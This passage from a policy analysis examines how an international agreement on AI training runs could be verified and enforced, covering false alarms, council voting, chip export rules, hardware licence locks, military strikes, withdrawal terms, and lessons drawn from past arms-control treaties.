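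Automatic triggers produce false alarms. Suppose the network watches 500 large sites in one country, and one of them hides a training run. If each year the network has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the guilty site and flags 4 per cent of the innocent ones, it will raise about 20 false alarms for each real one. The 4 per cent error rate may be optimistic, because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw power steadily day and night. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cheap remote checks first and sending people only when something looks wrong, which would reduce wasted visits.

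A government could also withhold data from the network, since it controls its own power grid and cloud companies. The agreement would have to treat missing data as an anomaly. Even then, an anomaly would only entitle inspectors to a visit, and soldiers could still keep them out.

The Uppsala proposal is for a treaty with many members. Its figures come from 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, and in the bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. The United States and China would probably insist on inspecting each other too, but they could still agree on a formula for triggering alarms that both could run on the same data. A great power might prefer inspections prompted by an alarm to inspections prompted by an accusation, since it could admit inspectors without conceding that its rival had a case. It would be much less willing to let a formula decide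 when inspectors could enter a military site.

### Deciding that someone cheated

Voting cannot settle a dispute between two parties, because each has one vote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods, has published two draft treaties that handle this problem differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives control to a council that starts with only the United States and China. The council's decisions must be unanimous, including any decision to order a challenge inspection, so either government could block an inspection of itself.

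The institute's other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. No member has a veto, and a simple majority can order an inspection, so eight votes are enough if all 15 members vote. This is the stricter design, but China would count how many of the other 14 members are American allies, and a future American government might count how many depend on Chinese loans.

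A snapback clause restores suspended restrictions without a majority vote. Suppose that when the declaration agreement began, the United States relaxed some chip controls and China relaxed some controls on rare minerals. Thirty days after either government filed a complaint, both sets of controls would return unless both governments voted to keep them relaxed. The accused state could not prevent this by voting no. But a government could file a complaint on a pretext, and a state that had stockpiled chips before cheating would lose little. Each government would also have to restore its own controls, and the dispute over the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran shows that states can deny a clause has taken effect.

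Designers can also reverse the burden of proof. Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation, or as a violation in itself. In the institute's drafts, operators must switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The accused state then has a reason to supply evidence quickly, because delay leaves its chips idle. But a state with a legitimate secret, such as a data centre that breaks codes, may be unable to clear itself without revealing it. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at such sites, but those sites would then be the best places to hide a training run.

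A veto can help enforcement if it applies to permission instead of punishment. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a medium-sized training run can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. If either refuses, the laboratory has to wait. The declaration agreement could work the same way, with a run counting as declared only once the other side had acknowledged it. But each government could then delay the other's research by withholding a signature. The institute's 15-member version avoids this by treating 30 days of silence as approval, unless the agency asks for more time.

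### Cutting off the supply of chips

The United States already enforces limits on AI computing abroad without a treaty. On 19 November 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, took effect for data centres anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s). The rule also requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

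The rule covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Companies that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before selling. In practice this reverses the burden of proof, and no other government had a vote on it.

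But the rule restricts other countries and not American laboratories, so China has no reason to help enforce it. It also controls who gets computing power, not how they use it, so computing power for a harmless weather model needs the same licence as computing power for a dangerous one. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will decide applications case by case, so Washington can make exceptions for friends and trade deals, as it did with nuclear exports to India.

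The legal basis is uncertain too. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau used to tell companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had asked Congress for a new law. The Bureau's own announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests a split within the government. Enforcement will also be difficult because the Bureau, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, is short of money and relies on outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for it for 2027, which they think would not close the gap.

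In the US–China case, cutting off chip supplies would penalize China quickly but would not work against the United States. The penalty would also weaken each time Washington used it, because it gives Chinese firms a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. China could respond by withholding minerals, but that would slow the next generation of American chips rather than stop a training run already under way.

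### Chips that need permission to run

Enforcement would be more even if it were built into the chips of both countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a valid digital licence, so withholding the licence would switch them off remotely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it, and compares this to giving each party a veto. A rival could then punish a violator by withholding approval, without a vote. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes licence withdrawal, trade restrictions and chips that deactivate themselves among its penalties.

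Shorter licences limit how much computing a country can do after it starts cheating. If licences last 30 days, a cheat with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 23 days, before its licences expired. With seven-day licences, it could complete less than a third of the run. But a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel could then shut down a country's AI services within a week.

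Deciding who controls the off switch is harder. If both governments must agree before anyone turns chips off, the accused government can block enforcement. If either can act alone, each can disable the other's hospitals, banks and military systems in a crisis, and each may be tempted to do it first. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any shutdown, which is a sensible protection against abuse but requires a neutral group that both great powers trust. Requiring approval only for large training runs would be safer than having a switch for every use, because withholding approval would leave existing services running.

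Nobody has yet shown that such locks would withstand tampering by a hostile state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the highest level of auditing, which includes taking sample chips apart, is not yet feasible. Chips without the locks would remain in use for years. China would also want locks that it had designed or inspected, since it could hardly trust one built by an American company.

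A less ambitious approach uses chips only to show what each side is doing and leaves the penalty to governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes states that see cheating and respond by ending their own compliance and verification. Either great power could do this without permission, but both would lose the warning the agreement was meant to provide.

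### Sabotage and air strikes

Scher and colleagues leave some enforcement to individual parties rather than to their two-member council. Article XII of their draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or group if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Unless time is short, the acting state must first try sanctions and other measures. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and limit the harm to civilians. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

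The council reviews the action only afterwards, so the accused state cannot block it in advance. But the council decides unanimously, so an American or Chinese government that misused the article could prevent a finding against itself. Under the 15-member version, a majority could make that finding.

Scher and colleagues argue that states already carry out such attacks without a treaty, and cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Writing the threat into a treaty would make it clearer what would provoke an attack, and the treaty's limits might restrain governments that would otherwise set their own. A state that believed a secret project could kill everyone would be unlikely to wait for a vote, even if the treaty required one.

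Enforcing an agreement with air strikes is dangerous because the target could be a nuclear power. China or the United States would be unlikely to regard missile strikes on its data centres as a measured response, and a promise made years earlier not to retaliate would count for little. The evidence of a violation may also be wrong, since a secret training run looks much like an ordinary one from outside. The threat of strikes could also undermine inspections, because a government that expects them will move its chips underground and stop publishing where they are, and one that has been attacked may shut inspectors out, as Iran did.

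Force makes more sense as a last resort against a small state or an armed group, but that does not solve the problem of a great power that cheats. Force would also be disproportionate for the declaration agreement, because a government that failed to report one training run would have broken a promise but would not have put everyone in immediate danger. Ordinary sanctions would be a more credible threat, because a rival might actually impose them.

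### Leaving the agreement

A great power can still withdraw from an agreement even if it loses every procedural dispute. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputation. Reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI and countries without it still gain from trading with each other, but Finke is uncertain whether they will.

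He recommends that a state give four months' notice before it leaves. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, so signatories that gave notice when construction began could resume training in time to stay ahead. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about seven in ten had notice periods longer than four months.

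Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. A state that wanted to cheat would then gain nothing by leaving, but a great power that had decided to leave would be very unlikely to obey. They concede that such barriers are hard to enforce and cite North Korea's departure from the NPT. A state is more likely to honour Finke's shorter notice period because it would lose less by waiting. In the declaration agreement, monitoring would continue during the four months, so the rival would see preparations for a run that needs only a few weeks.

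Neither proposal covers a party that stops cooperating without leaving, as Russia did when it suspended New START. An agreement could treat any suspension as notice of withdrawal. The other side could then start its own preparations without first having to show that the suspension was illegal.

### Why would a great power sign?

Great powers have to give up the most under the designs that leave a violator the least room to stall. One option is to combine strict enforcement with narrow rules. Suppose a government gains G from seeing its rival's training runs, loses D by revealing its own, and would lose L if it were ever wrongly penalized. It will sign only if the chance of that penalty is below (G−D)/L.

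| Agreement | G | D | L | Highest acceptable chance of a wrongful penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large runs, with extra inspections as the penalty | 10 | 4 | 20 | 30% |
| Declare large runs, with chips switched off | 10 | 4 | 100 | 6% |
| Cap large runs, with extra inspections as the penalty | 15 | 12 | 20 | 15% |
| Cap large runs, with chips switched off | 15 | 12 | 100 | 3% |

With these numbers, a government could accept an automatic penalty for failing to declare a run, even if the alarm system often made mistakes, as long as the penalty was only more inspections. It would want a veto or near-perfect evidence before letting anyone switch off its chips. Daley also recommends graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection and the suspension of market access.

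The weakness of this answer is that a penalty mild enough for governments to accept may be too mild to deter them. If a government values a secret training run at 30, a penalty of 20 will not stop it, even if discovery is certain. Narrow rules also become less effective as training methods improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a run of about 4 × 10^24 operations could produce what once took 10^26, and 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a hotel could complete it in three months. The parties could write yearly reductions of the threshold into the original agreement so that nobody had to approve them later, but detection would still get harder every year.

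The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which none of them can veto a challenge inspection. But in 1998 the US Congress passed a law that restored the American veto by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Any AI agreement would face the same risk of a member restoring its veto through domestic law, especially because inspectors would have to enter private companies and military sites.

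Trade might persuade a reluctant government to accept controls built into chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to these controls is adoption rather than engineering, and that chipmakers would gain a larger market if one standard satisfied every government. The United States could offer to sell China better chips on condition that the chips reported how they were used. China might accept while its own chips were worse, but the offer would become less attractive as Chinese chips improved. It would also give the United States no reason to put its own chips under the same controls.

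The two governments could also commit in small steps. In one scheme from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they take turns placing a few chips at a time under binding rules. If each committed a tenth of its chips per round, the shares they had committed would never differ by more than a tenth, so a broken promise would do little harm. This works for declared chips but not for hidden ones, and a government could stop once it had learned enough about its rival.

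None of this will persuade a government that expects its lead to become permanent. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If officials in Washington think this lead could decide the contest, they will see early warning mainly as help for Beijing, but if they expect China to catch up anyway, the same agreement would protect them from a Chinese surprise.

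## How well do past arms-control cases predict what happens with AI?

Most designs for AI agreements borrow from arms control, including its inspectors and notice periods. This makes sense only if governments treat AI roughly as they treated missiles and nerve gas. Testing that requires stating a pattern before the events it should predict, finding older cases that resemble the new one in the ways that matter, and checking the pattern against a record that could prove it wrong. For example, "No great power will admit a neutral inspector to its military laboratories" is testable because a single visit would refute it, while "Great powers follow their interests" is not, because any vote would fit it.

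### What the Uppsala database can show

Researchers at Uppsala University released a database of arms control agreements in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 professionals, researchers and students analysed it in a two-day research sprint on AI governance. One team, Wan and colleagues, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. At the highest level, an independent body such as the IAEA has access rights and can confirm what governments say. At lower levels, governments report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, the largest group, have no oversight. The team counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

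The team analysed 128 agreements in only two days, and several of these results need correcting. Its headline describes the 40 per cent as a share of "all regulated weapons", but it is a share of agreements. Some of those agreements need little oversight because they forbid things that hardly any government wanted to do. Wan and colleagues also use the word "independent" too generously. They apply it to the SALT agreements, the INF Treaty and START, but SALT relied on each side's own satellites, and under the other two the rivals inspected each other.

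The figure of zero for the 2000s is too low by at least one. On 8 September 2006, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan signed a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from their territories. According to the United Nations' *Central Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* page, the IAEA carries out all the verification, and each party must accept full safeguards and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. These terms meet the team's definition of verified compliance. NTI's *Central Asia Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* notes that the treaty, unlike those for the earlier zones in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, created no commission to oversee it, which may be why the coders left it out.

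The correction hardly changes the trend, and doesn't change it at all for the great powers. The five Central Asian states had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. The main American–Russian arms treaty of that decade, signed in Moscow in 2002, had no verification provisions of its own.

The 1990s look unusual. Another sprint team, Andersson Sundén and colleagues, found verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. If both teams counted in the same way, about half of those treaties date from the ten years around the collapse of the Soviet Union. The total may also shift slightly, since the Arms Control Association's *A New Arms Control Tool* (2026) lists the database at 129 agreements. The database's makers have a study of verification forthcoming, which should be more reliable than a two-day sprint.

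*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using criteria such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. START scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54. Agreements on the most dangerous weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest, but politics seemed to matter more than danger. The paper attributes the three treaties' high scores to symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the means and motive to demand strict checks from the other.

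The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got the fourth-highest score, which symmetry can't explain because only Iran accepted limits. A group of strong states can therefore also get thorough inspection by bargaining with a weaker one. The scale is flawed, since it puts the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, slightly above the Antarctic Treaty, whose leading members may send observers to any station at any time.

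### The agreements nobody reached

The database includes only agreements that were reached, which is a serious obstacle to using it for forecasts. It omits failed talks because they left no text to count. Examples include the 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers and the limits on air forces that governments discussed between the world wars. Smaller studies have the same problem. The five arrangements that Wasil and colleagues examined for lessons about AI all came into being.

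To see how misleading this can be, suppose governments consider 100 possible limits. Rivals could check half of them from outside, but checking the other half would require inspectors inside secret sites.

| | Checked from outside | Needs inspectors inside |
|---|---|---|
| Limits considered | 50 | 50 |
| Agreements reached | 30 | 5 |
| Agreements that governments obey | 24 | 4 |
| Success rate among agreements | 80% | 80% |
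| Success rate among limits considered | 48% | 8% |

A government deciding whether to open talks needs the bottom row, where the chance of success is six times lower. An analyst who looks only at the agreements will conclude that intrusive limits work as well as the others.

Selection may explain a more encouraging result from the sprint. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between the strictness of a treaty's verification and whether governments that signed it failed to ratify it. If anything, stricter treaties had slightly fewer missing ratifications. The paper suggests that credible checks may build confidence, and attributes most delays to domestic politics. But governments that could not tolerate inspectors had probably refused to sign, or had negotiated inspections out of the text beforehand.

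A better sample would start with proposed agreements. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* collects the arms control agreements that governments have proposed since 1945, whether or not they took effect. Even that list leaves out limits that leaders thought hopeless and never proposed. Under Fearon's theory, those are the limits with the worst enforcement problems. Coe and Vaynman avoided this difficulty by starting from arms races instead of treaties. Their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries, and in most of them the rivals agreed on little.

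The database can miss restraint as well as failure. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without a treaty, and neither the United States nor Russia appears to have expanded its nuclear forces quickly since New START expired. Governments could restrain AI in the same informal way, and a count of written agreements would miss it.

### Four expectations, scored

The table compares four patterns from the older cases with what governments did about AI between 2023 and November 2026.

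| Expectation from arms control | What happened with AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| States with the largest stake resist binding rules | Russia and the United States resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but China asked for new rules | Mixed |
| Texts weaken under consensus | The Geneva text of September 2026 lost its references to reliability and traceability | Borne out |
| Rivals prefer bilateral understandings to outside inspection | Trump and Xi reached a loose understanding, but nobody had offered them a treaty with inspectors | Untested |
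| Great powers back limits on others before limits on themselves | Washington restricts China's access to chips, but China regulated its own AI services in 2023 | Mixed |

The patterns predate the first AI summit, but choosing four of them in December 2026, after seeing how the talks went, makes this test easier to pass than a real forecast would have been.

The first expectation fits the evidence better when judged by the duties states accept rather than by their speeches, since neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted an international duty that would stop one of its laboratories. But the Council of Europe members that signed its AI convention had not ratified it by October 2026 either, and few of them build frontier models. Their delay is hard to explain by fear of losing a race, so part of the great powers' reluctance may have more ordinary causes.

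The consensus rule clearly weakened the Geneva text, since delegates listed what they had lost in the final bargaining. But the United States wrote its 2023 declaration on military AI alone and still weakened it before other governments signed. A consensus rule gives objectors a convenient way to act on their objections, but abolishing the rule would not remove those objections.

The arms control record is unusually clear about who inspects. In the Uppsala data, parties to bilateral treaties almost always inspect each other, while multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution about 47 per cent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that all ten clauses forbidding interference with satellites and similar national monitoring are in bilateral treaties. *Who Watches?*, by another sprint team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), similarly concluded that the number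 of parties predicts the type of inspector better than anything else.

AI talks have not yet gone far enough to show whether this pattern holds. The understanding on military AI and the channel for incidents involve no inspectors. Neither great power joined the Finnish and Norwegian call for independent evaluators, which fits the pattern, but that call set no rules and offered them nothing in return. A test would require a deal that both governments wanted and a choice between neutral inspectors and each other's.

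The fourth expectation comes mainly from the NPT, in which two rivals jointly restrained everyone else. American chip controls resemble it only in part, because the United States imposes them alone and China is their main target. The American and Chinese governments both limit their own companies through domestic law. The closest parallel would be a joint American and Chinese effort to keep dangerous AI capabilities from third countries and private groups. Dario Amodei's proposal for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could lead to such an effort, but the two governments have not yet taken it up.

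Even the expectation that came true, that early texts would be weak, is weak evidence that arms control is the right guide. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that AI diplomacy follows arms-control patterns, which would make weak early texts 90 per cent likely. The rival theory is that diplomats begin every new subject with vague wording, which would make weak texts 70 per cent likely. Seeing weak texts should then raise the observer's confidence in the arms-control theory only from 50 to 56 per cent.

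### Where AI differs from the older weapons

The most obvious difference between AI and past arms-control cases is that the same AI system can serve a hospital or an army. Vaynman and Volpe point out that this is a matter of degree, since every modern arms control deal has limited something with a civilian use. They sort technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into military and civilian life. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated. Either problem is manageable alone, but together they leave little room for an agreement.

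Missiles in silos are easy to recognise and separate from the civilian economy, while the equipment for germ weapons also makes beer and vaccines. Daley places frontier computing uneasily between them. Observers can find a large training cluster because it is a fixed industrial site with a heavy power supply, but they cannot tell from outside whether it is training a commercial product or a weapon. On this theory, governments should find it easier to limit the size of training runs than how people use the finished model. Limits on autonomous weapons should be harder still, because a drone can look the same whether or not a person chooses its targets.

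Engineers can sometimes make it easier to tell banned technology from permitted technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can yet show what an AI system will do, so AI's civilian uses make agreement harder for now.

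Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build frontier AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Companies can also move or withhold their products, which armies cannot do. *Signed but Not Sealed* cites Meta's decision to withhold a model from the EU. It also cites an assessment that put companies' average compliance with their voluntary promises to the White House at 53 per cent. An AI inspectorate would also have trouble hiring. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

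AI companies keep records that a secret weapons programme would not willingly keep. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that laboratories already log their experiments and use of computing power, and that most of them record employees' screens, so inspectors could begin with read-only access to those systems. This would make it cheap to monitor a cooperative company, but it would help less if a government had ordered the company to hide something.

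The speed of AI progress mostly makes agreement harder. The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from 1997 and still largely work, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to be superseded every 6 to 24 months. An AI treaty that took as long as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, would regulate obsolete systems. Fast change may also help agreement by shortening any country's lead. Daley thinks mutual warning is most attractive when neither side can be sure its advantage will last.

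Few companies make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so suppliers can enforce limits on AI with unusual force. Of the differences between AI and past arms-control cases, this one most favours control, though it helps the suppliers and their allies impose limits more than it helps them reach an agreement with China.

The last difference is that a missile mainly threatens the enemy, while AI developers also worry about losing control of their own systems, which would make cheating dangerous for the state that cheats. In the repeated game described earlier, with a huge prize and quick detection, restraint needed a discount factor of at least 0.89. Suppose that a state racing in secret also runs a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its system, with a payoff of −100 if it does. The expected payoff from cheating falls from 20 to 8, and the threshold falls to 0.71. If the risk is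 above about 14 per cent, cheating has a lower expected payoff than restraint even before anyone discovers it, so the agreement needs no punishment.

The danger of a country's own AI systems pushes it towards restraint only if its leaders believe in that danger, and the United States told the Security Council in September that it had kept its own progress safe. Even a deadly accident may not lead to restraint. The Soviet Union went on expanding its germ-weapons programme after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and a government may hide an accident before it learns from one.

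### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say AI differs because it is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, and developed by private groups, and because experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry, gives examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson.

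This is a good argument for reading nuclear history but a weaker one for forecasting from it. Concepts and ambitious ideas are not predictions, and warnings predict only failure. The sample is also selective, because Hatz included only works meant to draw insights for AI from the nuclear domain, whose writers presumably already thought the comparison was worth making.

The most useful warning comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a shared idea of what stability would mean. Nothing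 in the AI talks up to November 2026 contradicts this view.

Daley calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can copy the methods of verification, but the reason for restraint may be missing. Some nuclear treaties rested on the acceptance of parity, whereas an AI race might end in a lasting monopoly. Fujimoto and Benz also rely on nuclear history, partly because AI researchers already know its concepts, which helps communication but doesn't show that the two cases are alike. Even so, they suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits.

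Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He argues that preparation could reduce the problems of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear negotiators were able to handle. He recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. This advice assumes only that the opportunity may be brief, as the burst of verified agreements in the 1990s suggests, so no one has to predict when it will come.

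Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are among the sharpest sceptics and reject AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research group that has long doubted arms control, they argue that China wants AI agreements because it expects American courts to enforce the rules while China ignores them, and because it is behind and gains from anything that slows the leader. They compare this with German conduct under the Versailles treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War.

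Their evidence about China comes mainly from trade. They write that Beijing takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to prevent enforcement, and their example is the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. But a government that favours its own companies would not necessarily cheat on a security agreement. They could have used closer evidence, such as China's unauthorised reactor sales to Pakistan and its imports of North Korean coal above the UN limit in December 2016. Both cases support distrust, but in both China claimed to be following the rules, and outsiders could see what it was doing. American governments do not always obey the rules either, as shown by their concealment of missile silos and their secret germ-weapon projects.

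Under Dodge and Hochberg's second argument, China mainly wants to slow the United States, so it should be pressing for binding limits on training frontier models. That has not happened so far. China's Shanghai organisation sets no such limits, and in UN speeches China asks for access to technology at least as often as for regulation. Dodge and Hochberg also expect the organisation to spread technology to China and its partners, which would help explain this. They compare it with the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, some of whose training and equipment ended up in nuclear weapons programmes. That comparison is easier to test, since observers can track what members receive.

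Dodge and Hochberg also call verification against a hostile government almost impossible because computing time, model weights and talent cannot be inspected. According to their footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim. The claim is too strong. Although inspectors cannot count ideas, they can count chips and measure electricity, and the article itself identifies the machines that print chips as a point of control.

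### Forecasts with dates

Dated forecasts are the fairest test of these theories, but many of the dates attached to AI agreements are targets. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They missed the date, and in November 2026 gave themselves until 2028 to draw up an instrument that may not be legally binding. The target was optimistic, but missing it does not count as a failed forecast because Guterres had not predicted that governments would meet it.

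Scenarios are closer to forecasts. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the United States and China reach a deal on AI in 2028, with AI systems doing much of the negotiating. It is too early to judge how accurate the scenario is, and a deal in 2028 would confirm only that ending, since the race continues in the other. Boudreaux and colleagues' expectation is hard to test for a different reason. It states a condition for agreement but no date, so decades of failed talks would not necessarily disprove it.

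The Uppsala figures also allow a rough forecast. Governments concluded three agreements with real verification between 2000 and 2021, counting the Central Asian treaty, or about one every seven years. At that rate, the chance of at least one new verified agreement on any weapon in a given two-year period is about 24 per cent. At the rate of the 1990s, when there were 17 agreements in ten years, it is about 97 per cent. The forecast therefore depends on which period the late 2020s resemble. Relations between the great powers look more like those of the 2010s, which favours the lower figure. The chance of a verified agreement on AI in particular should be lower still, unless AI has become the subject governments most want to negotiate.

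If the older arms-control patterns hold for AI, any instrument that the parties in Geneva adopt by consensus in 2028 will contain no binding ban on a weapon that Russia or the United States already uses. The same patterns suggest that if Washington and Beijing agree to verify anything about AI, they will start with their own intelligence and inspections of each other, and leave neutral inspectors until later. A binding Geneva treaty with real prohibitions that both Moscow and Washington had accepted would be strong evidence against the arms-control view, as would an international inspector entering an American or Chinese laboratory before the two governments had inspected each other.
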